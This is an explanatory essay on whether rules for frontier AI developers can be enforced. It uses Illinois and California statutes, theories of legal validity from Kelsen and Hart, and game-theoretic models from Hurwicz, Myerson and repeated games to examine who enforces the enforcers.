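# Enforceability of AI governance rules and the regress of enforcement

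## What it means for a rule on AI companies to be enforceable

Laws on AI safety apply to companies, but they work through a chain of people. In a simple chain with four links, a company that develops AI must first follow its own safety framework, a document setting out how it will assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe. An outside auditor must check whether the company did so and report any breach. An attorney general, the chief legal officer of a US state, may then go to court and seek a fine. Finally, someone must see that the attorney general acts, because nothing changes for the company if the auditor's report is ignored. But whoever watches the attorney general can also fail to act, and so seems to need watching too. The *regress of enforcement* is the series that arises if every rule that secures another rule needs a further rule to secure it.

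Most of this chain is now law in Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires the largest developers to comply with their own frameworks and hire an independent auditor every year, both from January 2028. No US state had required such audits before, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Only the attorney general may sue for the penalties, but the Act does not require a suit, so the fourth link is missing. California's SB 53 is already in force and has a shorter chain, with no compulsory audit. According to the National Law Review, the state's attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

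### The parties

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers often set the threshold by *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model. In Illinois the threshold is 10^26 operations, including those used in later rounds of training. The heavier duties, including the audit, apply only to developers whose yearly revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

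In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define the frontier by ability instead, counting any system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Their reason is that what a system can do bears more directly on its risks than the amount of computing used to build it. They may well be right about risk, but for enforcement a count of operations has the advantage that an official can check it against records of chips and hours, whereas a developer can argue at length about whether its model is eleven months behind or thirteen.

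A *compute provider* supplies or rents out the chips and data centres for this work. A single processor performing a million billion operations per second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26 operations, so developers spread the job over many thousands of processors, and those who do not own enough must rent them. The provider therefore has some chance of noticing a very large training run, and can cut it off.

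*Evaluators* and *auditors* both check developers, and the same organisation can be both. An evaluator tests a model or a developer's safeguards, and might find that a model gives useful help with a nerve agent. An auditor checks the developer's conduct and claims against a stated standard and reports the result. For example, an auditor might check whether the developer ran the tests that its framework promised, and whether the executive who approved the release saw the results. Brundage and colleagues define an *audit* as a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. An audit can include evaluation, and also what they call verification, which is confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for its training compute.

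The last two parties are public. A *regulator* supervises companies under a law. Depending on the law, it may write detailed rules, collect reports or impose penalties. Under the American state laws, an attorney general does part of this job. A *court* decides whether a breach took place and orders payment, but only after somebody brings it a case.

Besides fines, regulators have one other important tool, the *licence*, which is a permission without which an activity is unlawful. The authority that grants a licence can refuse, suspend or revoke it. Fines require an official to pursue the company, so a developer carries on as before if the official does nothing. A developer that needs a licence has to apply for it and has no right to start until it is granted, though somebody still has to stop a developer that starts anyway. From January 2027, large developers must have a current disclosure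 statement on file before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. This requirement closely resembles a licence, except that the Illinois General Assembly gave the state agency no express power to reject a proper filing.

### Three senses of "enforceable"

Calling a rule enforceable can mean any of three things, which are easy to confuse.

- The rule is enforceable *on paper* if the law attaches a penalty to breach.
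- It is enforceable *by duty* if some identifiable person has both the power to impose that penalty and the duty to do so.
- It is enforceable *in practice* if the penalty is likely enough, and heavy enough, to change what the company does.

A rule can be enforceable on paper but not in practice. Suppose a state passes a law requiring every developer to test a new model, before release, for its ability to help someone make a dangerous virus. The fine for skipping the test is $1 million, but the legislators forget to say who collects it. A developer skips the test and a newspaper finds out. The health department, the police and the attorney general each correctly explain that collecting the fine is not their job, so the developer never pays it.

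The legislature then creates a commissioner who must fine every known breach. The commissioner is honest and works hard, but has a staff of two and no right to see company records, and catches about one skipped test in twenty. Skipping the test lets the developer release its model a month early and earn an extra $30 million. The fine is $1 million, so the expected fine is only $50,000. The developer therefore keeps skipping tests, even though the rule is now enforceable by duty and the commissioner always fulfils that duty.

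The arithmetic is general. Let *G* be what a company gains from a breach, *F* the size of the penalty, and *p* the probability that the penalty actually arrives. A company that cares only about money will break the rule whenever

*G* > *p* × *F*.

In the invented state, *p* is 1/20, so the fine would have to exceed $600 million before honesty became the more profitable choice. The economist Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, uses much the same test: enforcement succeeds when illegal moves are less attractive than legal ones. The value of *p* depends on everyone in the chain of enforcement. An auditor who does not look hard lowers it, and so does an attorney general with other priorities.

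The real fines look small by this test. The Illinois General Assembly capped them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The first fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and far less for the big laboratories. The size of the fines doesn't settle whether developers will comply, because *F* should include everything a company loses from a breach, and a public finding that it broke its own safety rules might frighten customers and investors much more than the fine does.

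### Validity and efficacy

The legal philosophers' terms *validity* and *efficacy* help to distinguish these senses. *Validity* is a rule's standing as part of a legal system, whether or not people follow it. *Efficacy* is the degree to which people act as the rule requires. The contrast is central to the work of the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law* illustrates it with a newly enacted law, which is valid before anyone has had a chance to comply with it. The Illinois duty to follow a safety framework is in this position in December 2026. Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, was valid law for over a decade, with police and courts behind it, but Hurwicz cites it as a rule that nobody managed to enforce effectively.

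Kelsen held that a single rule can remain valid while everyone ignores it, but only if people generally follow the legal order it belongs to. A rule's validity therefore ultimately depends on how people behave across the whole system.

A rule can also be efficacious, meaning that developers follow it, without being enforceable in practice. A developer may follow its framework because its engineers believe in it or a large customer insists, though perhaps no official could have compelled it to. Compliance while the framework is easy to follow is therefore weak evidence that anyone could compel it. Better evidence would come from how the developer acts when following the framework would hurt its business, for example when the framework calls for a delay and a rival is about to release first.

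### First-order rules, enforcing rules and the last enforcer

The opening chain contains two kinds of rule. A *first-order rule* applies to the party whose conduct matters, as "follow your safety framework" applies to the developer. An *enforcing rule* requires someone to act when somebody breaks another rule. "Fine any developer that does not follow its framework" is an enforcing rule, and it applies to an official. Legislators often combine the two in one sentence, as in the Illinois provision that a developer which fails to comply with its own framework "shall be subject to a civil penalty". This wording makes it easy to forget that the developer and the official must each do something, and that the developer's breach does not by itself bring about the official's response.

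Unusually, the developer writes most of this first-order rule. Under the Illinois law, the developer may also revise the rule, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that finds its framework inconvenient can therefore sometimes change a commitment instead of breaking it, which leaves even diligent enforcers with no violation to act on.

Permission to punish is weaker than an enforcing rule. If the law only permits the attorney general to sue, an attorney general who never sues has broken no rule. Lawyers call this freedom *enforcement discretion*. The definition of "enforceable by duty" requires a duty as well as a power because an official who has only the power can stop the chain without doing anything wrong.

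The *last enforcer* in an arrangement is the person or body that no further rule punishes for failing to act. Under the Illinois Act, taken by itself, that is the attorney general. Voters can vote out an inactive attorney general, but no rule requires them to. An arrangement can have more than one last enforcer. The Act requires the auditor to describe any material departure from the law's requirements, but its penalties for noncompliance apply to developers, so an auditor who overlooks a breach faces no fine under the Act. The auditor might still face penalties under other law or damage to their reputation.

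Rank has little to do with who the last enforcer of a rule is. A state's supreme court outranks the attorney general in most legal respects, but it cannot fine a developer that nobody has sued. The last enforcer can be a fairly junior official with a heavy workload.

### Who makes the enforcer act, and who gave the enforcer the right

The question "Who stands behind the attorney general?" is ambiguous. It can mean "Who will make the attorney general act?", which leads to the regress of enforcement, or "Who gave the attorney general the right to act?", which leads to a different series, the *regress of authority*.

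California law illustrates the regress. The state's attorney general may seek penalties from a frontier developer because the legislature passed SB 53. The legislature may pass such laws because the California Constitution empowers it to, and that constitution draws its validity from the US Constitution, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The series ends there because no higher legal rule authorised the US Constitution. Kelsen concluded that anyone who treats these rules as binding law must presuppose that the first constitution is valid, and he called that presupposition the basic norm.

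Legal authority to penalize an AI company can exist without any actual penalty, and the reverse is also possible. An attorney general with full legal authority may never open a case. If a cloud company breaches its own contract by cutting off a customer whose training run looks suspicious to it, it imposes a heavy penalty that it had no right to impose.

The two regresses also differ in what could end them. A presupposition may be enough to end the regress of authority, where the problem is how to make sense of a claim that people ought to obey. Only a fact about what people will do can end the regress of enforcement. If every lawyer in California presupposes that the attorney general will sue, and the attorney general does not, the developer pays nothing.

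This worry about enforcers is much older than AI. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that the city's guardians must not get drunk, and Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. About five centuries later, the Roman poet Juvenal wrote about husbands who keep their wives under guard. He asked who will guard the guards, and clearly thought the guards could not be trusted either.

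People who design oversight for AI tend to share Juvenal's worry about who will guard the guards. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors", a body that could hold auditors to account, for example by revoking their accreditation, under standards that need the government's final approval. But this body might also fail to act, and so might the government behind it. Does every rule then need another rule to enforce it, and if not, what ensures that the last one is enforced?

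## The argument that every enforcing rule needs another

The argument that enforcement can never be complete has four premises:

1. A rule binds people only if something secures its observance.
2. Only a further rule that punishes breach can secure it.
3. The further rule secures nothing unless it binds people too.
4. A legal order contains a finite number of rules.

So at least one rule does not bind, and neither does anything that rests on it.

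In the invented state, developers must test their models for help with dangerous viruses. By the first two premises, this duty binds only if another rule punishes developers who skip the test, so the state has a commissioner who must fine them. By the third premise, the commissioner's duty must also bind, which requires a board that must dismiss commissioners who fail to act, and then someone who must deal with a board that fails to act. If the statute book ends at the board, no rule punishes the board, so its duty does not bind. The commissioner's duty then does not bind either, and neither does the developers'. Every chain of enforcing rules ends somewhere, so the argument implies that no law binds anyone, including laws on AI and the law against murder.

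Most people will suspect that a premise is false, and the argument's early proponents agreed. Leon Petrażycki (1867–1931), a legal theorist of the St Petersburg school, set out the argument in the 1909 edition of his *Theory of Law and State*. Following him, the Russian-born sociologist Nicholas Timasheff wrote in 1939 that securing a rule of degree *n* takes a rule of degree *n* + 1. The number of rules is finite, so the rules that prescribe sanctions must eventually depend on rules that do not. Both writers concluded that law can exist without coercion. A sceptic about AI law can use the same series to conclude that nothing binds, but only by keeping the premise they rejected, that law requires coercion.

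### Kelsen's reply

In *General Theory of Law and State*, first published in 1945, Kelsen (1961) cites both men and answers the argument in about a page, under the title "The Never-ending Series of Sanctions". He had good reason to answer it, because he thought coercion was what distinguished law from morality and religion. All three forbid murder, but only law does so by providing that another person shall use organised force against the murderer.

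His reply describes a small legal order. Norm *n* provides that if someone steals, an official shall punish the thief. Norm *n* + 1 provides that if the official does not punish the thief, another official shall punish the first official. The order has no norm *n* + 2.

Kelsen accepts that nothing secures norm *n* + 1, and that no legal order can secure all its rules by sanctions. But he denies that a rule needs such backing to be law. In his words, "a rule is a legal rule because it provides for a sanction". Norm *n* + 1 provides for a punishment, so it is a legal rule whether or not another rule enforces it. Every rule in the order can therefore provide for a sanction, even though one of them has no sanction behind it.

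Kelsen also distrusted the word "enforceable". The English jurist Thomas Holland had defined a law as a general rule of conduct that a sovereign political authority enforces. But officials impose a sanction only after somebody has broken the rule, so every fine is evidence that the rule failed to control someone's behaviour. Kelsen therefore distinguished the "subject", who obeys or disobeys the rule, from the "organ", the official who carries out the sanction. If a state fines AI developers every month, its officials are applying sanctions but developers are still breaking the rules, so it is unclear whether to call those rules well enforced.

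The reply works as a defence of a definition of law, but it is much less useful to someone drafting a statute, because it concerns validity, whereas policy needs efficacy. A legislator still has a problem if norm *n* + 1 is valid law but nobody will ever apply it.

Kelsen's theory also depends on efficacy, because it treats a norm as valid only if it belongs to a legal order that people generally follow. So most people, including officials, must be following most of the rules for some reason. Kelsen has just conceded that fear of legal punishment cannot be the reason at every level of enforcement, but his answer to the regress doesn't explain what the reason is.

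It is not even clear that Kelsen's officials have to act. According to a footnote to the passage, carrying out a sanction is not always a legal duty. Paulson (2012), in *La interpretación débil de la autoridad en la Teoría Pura del Derecho*, argues that most of Kelsen's writing supports a "weak" reading of legal authority, on which an authority is somebody with a legal power. On this reading, the law empowers an official to impose a sanction, but that power alone does not oblige the official to use it. If Paulson is right, Kelsen's legal order is much like the Illinois Act, which allows the attorney general to sue but does not require it.

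### Rules that bind without a punishment behind them

Force is not enough to make a command binding. In Kelsen's example, a bandit demands cash and can easily get it, but his victim has no obligation to pay. The first premise makes the converse claim, that a rule cannot bind unless something secures it. The best-known argument against this claim comes from the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

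In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart contrasted two ways of looking at a rule. Someone who watches a busy junction for long enough can predict that cars will usually stop at a red light without knowing that there is a rule. Drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop, and as grounds for criticising anyone who does not. Hart called the drivers' attitude, which involves accepting the rule as a standard for their own conduct and for other people's, the *internal point of view*. On his account, a group has a rule of this kind because its members share this acceptance. Punishment may follow a breach, but the obligation does not consist in the likelihood of punishment.

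Hart expected this attitude only of officials, who must accept common standards for deciding what counts as law. Ordinary citizens may obey out of fear or habit, and a legal system can survive that. Hart's highest rule is therefore a social rule, which exists because officials practise it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts it with Kelsen's basic norm, which Kelsen thought people had to presuppose.

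Norm *n* + 1 can therefore bind the last official without any norm *n* + 2, provided that officials in that system regard punishing a colleague who fails to enforce the rules as part of their job. This explains convincingly why the last official has an obligation, but it gives less assurance of enforcement, because officials can stop accepting a duty. An office that has not brought a case for ten years may no longer accept its duty to do so, even though nobody has repealed it.

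The first premise also leaves out rules that nobody can breach. Suber, in *The Dilemma*, summarises Hart's distinction between primary rules, which impose duties, and secondary rules, which confer powers, such as the power to pass laws, make contracts, leave property by will, or decide with authority that someone has broken a primary rule. A man who signs his will without the necessary witnesses commits no offence, but the will is invalid. If only the attorney general may sue a developer and a county prosecutor files the case instead, the court can throw it out. Nobody has to punish the prosecutor, so the series of punishments never starts.

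Legislators can easily avoid an unenforced duty at the top of the chain by giving the top official a power to enforce but no duty to do so. Such power-conferring rules end the regress, but they leave the official free to decide whether to enforce.

### Reasons to act other than a penalty

The second premise allows only one way to secure a rule, and it is wrong about how people behave. Kelsen himself describes a man who pays his debts because he wants people to keep lending to him. No law promises him credit for paying, but reliable payers get it. Kelsen also quotes Eugen Ehrlich, a founder of the sociology of law, who thought that people rarely consider the possibility of a court order. Ehrlich thought they do their duty because otherwise they might quarrel with their relatives, lose their jobs or customers, or get a reputation for dishonesty.

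Petrażycki looked for the answer in feelings. In *Leon Petrażycki's Theory of Law*, Fittipaldi translates a passage about an honest man who is offered money to commit perjury or poison someone. The idea of the act repels him so strongly that it crushes the temptation or prevents it from arising, without his comparing the bribe with the likely sentence. Fittipaldi adds that in a less honest man the repulsion may be too weak to overcome the temptation. According to *The Views of Nicholas Korkunov, Leon Petrażycki and Pitirim Sorokin on Violation of Law* (Potseluev, 2017), Petrażycki also objected to the coercion theory because many lawbreakers are never punished. This would be hard to explain if the law depended on punishment alone.

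It is uncertain how much these other motives achieve. Kelsen thought that nobody had properly investigated why people obey the law, and he warned against inferring fear from obedience. The warning also applies to inferring conscience. Ladavac's *Coercion and Sanctions as Elements of Normative Systems* discusses the American legal theorist Frederick Schauer's sceptical view that when people think they should do something other than what the law requires, they comply less often than one might assume. Schauer concluded that modern legal philosophy had been wrong to play down coercion.

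A legislature that sets a fine for skipping a safety test has presumably decided that conscience and reputation are not enough to make developers run it. It might still be reasonable to rely on them for the attorney general. In the invented state, a developer that skips a test earns an extra $30 million, while the commissioner who overlooks it only avoids a few hours of work. A fairly modest sense of duty can outweigh that benefit to the commissioner. This comparison holds only if the developer cannot share its gain with officials, and companies have legal ways to do so, such as giving a friendly official a well-paid job after they leave office.

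The will to enforce may also weaken at higher levels. *Proto-Regress Argument Schemas* (Wieland, 2010) quotes the philosopher Roy Sorensen on a similar series, in which people have a duty to find out their duties, and a duty to find out about that duty: "prosecutorial enthusiasm for catching the shirker diminishes as one ascends levels". Most people want to see a thief punished. Fewer get angry about the judge who let the thief off, and very few about the board that failed to discipline the judge. So the last enforcer tends to face less temptation than the developer, but also less pressure. Which matters more will vary from office to office.

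In Kelsen's history of early law, the last enforcer is a dead man's soul. The relatives of a murdered man must enforce the rule against killing by taking revenge on the killer's group. Kelsen thought they did so because they feared that the dead man's soul would send sickness and death to relatives who left him unavenged. The anthropology is speculative, but such a belief would end the regress, because people who held it would expect the soul to punish them without anyone having to enforce its duty. Attorneys general need some other motive to enforce a rule.

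### Why the premises do not hold together

The third premise, that an enforcing rule achieves nothing unless it also binds, is too strong. A developer will be deterred if it expects somebody to enforce the rule, even if nobody is required to. Suppose a law lets any resident sue a developer that skips its tests and keep half of the $1 million fine. No resident has a duty to sue, but the developer still has good reason to expect a lawsuit, because any of several million people could make $500,000 by bringing one.

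Much of the argument's force comes from an ambiguity in the word "bind", and neither of the word's two meanings makes all the premises true. If a rule binds when it is valid law, the first premise is false, because a law against theft remains valid for the judge even if the thief escapes, as Kelsen pointed out. If a rule binds when people generally do what it requires, the first premise is almost a tautology, and the argument depends on the claim that only a further punishing rule can make people comply. The example of the man with the good credit shows that this claim is false.

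The sceptical conclusion therefore does not follow, and a law can work without an endless chain of enforcers. But the argument's failure shows only that something other than another rule can make the last enforcer act, not that anything will do so in Illinois or California.

### One rule that covers every official

The fourth premise is that the number of rules is finite, but Suber names two legal theorists who thought it was infinite. Ronald Dworkin argued that nobody can cleanly separate one legal rule or principle from the next, and Robert Birmingham counted the solution to each distinct legal problem as a new rule. Suber replies that neither would accept an infinity of duplicates that differ only in their place in a series, which is what the regress would need. Infinitely many rules would not help much anyway, since the state would still have a limited number of people to carry them out.

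A more promising idea is to write one rule that also applies to its own enforcement. Suppose the statute provides: "Any official who fails in a duty, including a duty under this section, shall lose a year's salary, and every other official shall help to collect it." This covers a commissioner who does not fine a developer, a colleague who does not dock the commissioner's pay, another who overlooks that colleague's failure, and so on without limit. The state then has a finite number of rules, and every duty it places on officials carries a punishment.

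There is nothing illogical about such a rule. Black (1996), in *Legal Validity and the Infinite Regress*, examines a parallel problem in which each legal norm gets its justification from another. He shows that four claims cannot all be true:

- There are valid norms.
- Every valid norm needs another valid norm, or itself, to justify it.
- No norm justifies itself, either directly or through a circle of other norms.
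- The series of justifying norms does not go on for ever.

If "enforces" replaces "justifies" in the regress argument, the self-applying rule breaks the ban on circles. The word "further" in the argument implies this ban, although it isn't listed as a premise.

Rules that apply to themselves sometimes cause paradoxes. Suber's main subject is a constitution's amendment clause. If lawmakers use the clause to abolish or restrict itself, the new law seems to contradict the authority it rests on. A rule that punishes neglect of itself doesn't have this problem, because it never authorises anything inconsistent with itself.

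The rule can run out of people willing to enforce it. Suppose a state has forty officials, and one of them, the commissioner, ignores a developer's breach. The other thirty-nine then have a duty to collect her salary as a penalty. If thirty-eight of them fail to do so, the remaining official has to punish thirty-nine colleagues. If he fails too, all forty have broken the rule, and nobody else has the power to apply it.

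Every other official is required to apply the rule to the last one, but nobody will if they have all chosen not to enforce it. The statute leaves no gap between the rules, but it doesn't determine what the officials do. Its text would be the same whether all forty did their duty or none did. Each official's choice may depend on what the others seem likely to do, which is a question for the theory of repeated games.

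### Refuting a definition and failing to solve a problem

An infinite regress can show two quite different things, and Wieland uses Juvenal's guards to separate them.

A regress argument can refute a claim. Suppose that every unreliable person has a guard, every guard is unreliable, and at least one unreliable person exists. Together, these claims imply an infinite series of guards. If there are only nineteen guards, as in Wieland's example, at least one of the claims must be false. Wieland rejects the claim that every unreliable person has a guard. This conclusion is modest, because many unreliable people might still have one.

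A regress can also show that a remedy never works. If a guard is no use until he is guarded himself, then anyone who hires one must hire a second, who is no use until there is a third, and so on. There is always another guard to hire first, so hiring guards never gets anyone guarded. This conclusion is far more severe, and it holds even if there is no shortage of guards.

The refuting regress defeats the idea that a norm is whatever has a sanction behind it. *Sanctions and the Notion of Morality* (1993) uses it against philosophers who make sanctions part of the definition of a moral norm, including Jan Narveson, who wrote that an act is obligatory or wrong if its performance or nonperformance "should be universally reinforced". The word "should" introduces another norm, this time about reinforcement. If that norm is also moral, then by the same account there must be a norm about reinforcing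 the reinforcement. To find out whether "do not lie" is a moral norm, one would first have to find out whether "punish liars" is one, and before that whether "punish those who fail to punish liars" is one, and so on without end, so the definition never gives an answer.

This objection applies only to the claim that a norm is moral because another norm prescribes punishment for breaking it. Someone might still believe that every moral norm happens to come with such a norm. The 1993 article calls this view, which requires infinitely many norms, "somewhat awkward, but perhaps defensible". It also extends the objection to other kinds of norm, including legal ones, arguing that nobody can distinguish one system of norms from the rest by the sanctions that back it. Kelsen's theory avoids the objection because it defines legal norms as norms *about* sanctions.

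If a rule is defined as a duty whose breach will be punished, the rules that tell officials to punish would not count as rules. People who dismiss a safety duty as "not really a rule" because nobody will punish a breach may sometimes be relying on this definition.

A regress of enforcement threatens institutions only if adding another enforcer never solves the problem. For example, Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", an accreditation body that may go easy on auditors just as auditors may go easy on developers. If this body is worthless until another makes it reliable, and the same is true of every further body, no number of them will help.

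That condition seldom holds, because real supervisors, unlike Juvenal's guards, are usually of some use even when nobody supervises them. An accreditation body that answers to nobody might still catch one negligent auditor in three, and auditors who knew this would have some reason to be careful. The supervisor's task may also be easier than the auditor's, since checking whether an auditor looked at the test records takes less work than reconstructing what happened at the developer.

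The regress is most damaging when each new enforcer shares the weakness of the one below. Suppose auditors are lenient because developers pay their fees. If developers also fund the body that accredits the auditors, that body has the same reason to be lenient. An accreditation body funded from another source may have faults, but they will be different from the auditors'.

### A duty to inspect with no remedy

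Under a hypothetical statute, a national AI regulator "shall inspect every frontier developer once a year". Neither the statute nor any other law provides for a failure to inspect, so no court can order an inspection and no minister can dismiss anyone for missing one. Is this duty a rule?

Kelsen's reply to the regress is of limited help with the duty to inspect. He counted norm *n* + 1 as law because it contained a sanction, but the duty to inspect neither contains a sanction nor is backed by one. He knew that constitutions contain many such provisions, and he treated them as fragments of longer rules. On that approach, the complete rule would be roughly that if the regulator inspects a developer and finds a breach, and a court agrees, the developer shall pay a fine. Inspection becomes a condition for the fine rather than a duty. This position is consistent, but it discards the legislature's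 decision to make inspection mandatory.

Black's test is more useful. A norm belongs to a legal system if the courts would act on it if it came up in a case. He distinguishes acting on a norm from enforcing it. English courts recognise constitutional conventions, the unwritten practices that govern how ministers and Parliament behave, but do not enforce them. The duty to inspect could come up in court even though nobody can sue over a missed inspection. A developer might lock its doors and argue that the inspectors had no right to be there. Or the regulator might sack an employee for insisting on an inspection, and the employee might challenge the dismissal. In either case, a judge could rely on the statute to decide what the regulator was supposed to do.

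Under Hart's approach, we look at how the regulator's officials treat their duty. A director who misses a year, apologises to the legislature, and asks for money to hire more inspectors is treating the duty as a standard she has failed to meet. If nobody in the office thinks a missed year calls for an explanation, the duty may still be valid law, but the officials have stopped accepting it in Hart's sense.

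The duty is therefore a rule, and it matters that the law says "shall" rather than "may". If the law only permits inspections, a director who skips them has made a lawful choice. If it requires them, she has broken the law, and her own lawyers can tell her so and a newspaper can report it. That will be enough to make some directors carry out the inspections. But a developer thinking of skipping its tests has little reason to care whether philosophers would call the regulator's duty a rule. It needs to know whether the inspectors will come, and the director's likely behavior is a better guide to that.

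## How a limited number of enforcers can hold one another to the rules

Whether the inspectors come depends on what they would gain by coming and lose by staying in the office, and the same is true of whoever supervises them. Hurwicz used game theory to study this problem and concluded that a finite number of self-interested people can sometimes keep one another honest.

### The legal game and the true game

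A *game* consists of players, the moves open to each of them, and what each gets from every combination of moves. Hurwicz's *legal game* contains only the moves that the rules permit, while his *true game* also includes illegal moves. Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, gives the example of chess, where either player could illegally grab the other's king. Players refrain because doing so would damage their reputations outside chess.

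In the legal game for the invented state with the virus-testing law, a developer can choose how to test its model. In the true game, it can also skip the test, fake the results, or offer the commissioner a job. The commissioner has extra moves as well, such as taking no action on the file.

On the strictest version of Hurwicz's test for successful enforcement, every illegal move must be worse than some legal one whatever the other players do. Hurwicz thought this too demanding, because a normally law-abiding person may lose by staying honest while everyone else cheats. Myerson therefore proposed a weaker test, on which each player needs a reason to obey only when the others are obeying. Let *c* be any combination of legal moves by the other players, and *U* the player's own payoff. The rules are enforceable if, for every illegal move *d*, the player has some legal move *a* such that

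*U*(*a*, *c*) > *U*(*d*, *c*).

An arrangement is *self-enforcing* if each party, including each official who enforces the rules, does best by doing its part as long as the others do theirs.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of moves in which no player gains by changing only their own move. Hurwicz argued that an equilibrium of the legal game still needs enforcement, though economists sometimes say that Nash equilibria do not. Suppose the testing law lets a developer choose between an in-house test for $2 million and an outside test for $3 million. The in-house test is the developer's best legal move, but it would earn an extra $30 million by skipping the test, an option the legal game leaves out. Hurwicz also objected that the legal game treats its outcomes as automatic. If the rules prescribe a fine, somebody must have the money, staff and information to collect it.

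The useful equilibria are therefore those of the true game, and finding them requires a list of everything people might do. Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018), in *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*, point out that real designers cannot write such a list. Much of the argument among the drafters of the US Constitution was about which outcomes a given set of rules would produce, rather than which outcomes were best. Drafters of AI laws have the same problem. The Illinois legislators presumably foresaw that a developer might split itself into smaller companies, since they count affiliates' revenue, but they will have missed other moves.

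### Where Hurwicz stops the series

Hurwicz's first way to stop the regress is a physical device. Some car parks have spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave by the wrong exit, and nobody has to guard the spikes. He also mentions tribes in Washington state that left offenders on an island without a boat. This works if the breach is a physical act that a device can block or punish, and if somebody installs the device and nobody removes it. Controls built into AI chips might limit some uses of the chips, but a physical device cannot detect a dishonest safety report. Hurwicz thought physical devices were perhaps the least important of his answers.

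The people Hurwicz called *intervenors* were more important. They want the rules kept and can make lower officials keep them, through legal power, money, charisma or public respect. A scrupulous junior auditor whose boss can rewrite the report has the motive but not the means. Hurwicz thought intervenors were perhaps rare but did exist, and that well-functioning societies tried to choose their judges and rulers from among them. They are hard to tell apart from candidates who only seem committed to the rules in an interview. An arrangement that depends on one intervenor also fails when she retires, or when a government that dislikes her decisions replaces her.

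Voters can fill the role of intervenors where there are none. In Hurwicz's example, the officials who should enforce a safety law are corrupt, and so are their supervisors, but the supervisors hold elective office. The voters want protection and can vote the supervisors out, which gives the supervisors a selfish reason to make their subordinates enforce the law. The series of enforcers ends with the voters because they are also the people whom the law protects. But they have to find out about the failure and care enough to change their votes. People notice a rise in burglaries, but an attorney general who quietly shelves an auditor's report on an AI company may lose no votes, particularly if nothing has gone wrong yet.

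Ambition can also lead unelected officials to enforce the rules against one another. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Higher judicial officials set up a sting operation and prosecuted them. Hurwicz thought it reasonable to believe that the judicial officials acted out of self-interest, since the case advanced their careers and protected them from blame for the corruption. This works only if someone with power takes no share of the bribes and exposing wrongdoing leads to promotion. But ambition can also make a prosecutor prefer a spectacular case to an important but tedious one about missing test records.

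A state can also give officials a financial reason to be honest. Myerson draws on a model by the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler, in which an official forfeits a large future reward if evidence of abuse comes to light. The reward must be at least the profit from abuse divided by the probability of discovery. If a developer would pay a commissioner $200,000 to overlook a skipped test, and such deals are discovered one time in ten, her future reward must be at least $2 million. Becker and Stigler suggested that officials could fund part of the reward by posting a bond on appointment. But then whoever controls appointments gains by convicting an innocent commissioner and selling her post again, so somebody has to watch the person who judges her.

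Hurwicz's last answer is to arrange the guards in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Guard 1 also watches guard 3, so no fourth guard is necessary. Hurwicz says the circle works if watching somebody makes that person honest, but assuming this means assuming most of what we wanted to establish.

Myerson noticed that guard 1 has to assess a judgement that is partly about herself, because guard 3's job is to judge how well guard 2 watches guard 1. Each guard must know a good deal about all the others, and Myerson concluded that some of the judging had to be collective. In his account, the powerful officials of a state form something like a court, where they all hear the evidence against any one of them. If they punish a colleague unjustly, they stop trusting one another, and each starts to abuse his own office while he can. They all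 then stand to lose their privileges, so they have a reason to judge fairly.

### One instruction for every level

The theory of *repeated games* shows when such a circle of enforcers can work. In a repeated game, the same parties meet every period and can respond to what the others did before. The *discount factor*, δ, measures how much they care about the future. It is the value today of one unit of income next period. It lies between 0 and 1, and is lower if the parties are impatient or the arrangement may soon end.

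Suppose that three audit firms, A, B and C, check one another's work. Customers pay each firm 1.4 per period for its seal of approval as long as all three do their checks. The checks cost each firm 1, so each nets 0.4. A firm that skips its checks saves the 1 and keeps 1.4 for that period. The other firms and the customers then find out, checking collapses, and everyone gets 0 for ever. A firm that keeps checking expects

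0.4 + 0.4δ + 0.4δ² + … = 0.4/(1 − δ).

Skipping does not pay if 0.4/(1 − δ) is at least 1.4, so δ must be at least 5/7, or about 0.71.

If a period is a year and the firms discount the future at 10% a year, δ is about 0.91 and the arrangement holds. If there is also a 30% chance each year that the whole market for seals disappears, δ falls to about 0.64 and each firm does better by cheating now. If the firms review one another's work only every *k* years, a firm that cheats collects 1.4 a year for *k* years before anyone notices, and the condition becomes δ^*k* ≥ 5/7. With δ at 0.91, reviewing every three years is often enough to deter cheating, but every four years is not.

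Nobody has to force the firms to carry out this threat, because once checking has collapsed, a firm that kept checking alone would spend 1 and earn nothing. But B and C suffer as much as A does for A's offence. They would all be better off if B and C forgave A and everyone started again, and if A expects that to happen, the threat won't deter it.

It would be better to punish only A, but B and C may not want to do it, which brings back the regress. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) shows how quickly the required punishments can lengthen. In one example, a player gains 1 by cheating, and the other loses 2 in every period he spends punishing the cheat. Suppose honest play is worth 0.1 a period and nobody discounts the future. The first punishment has to last more than 10 periods to wipe out the gain. To make the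 punisher carry it out, the punishment he faces for refusing has to last more than 200 periods, and the punishment backing that one more than 4,000. If the players discount the future, the later threats stop working, because they care little about what happens in period 4,000.

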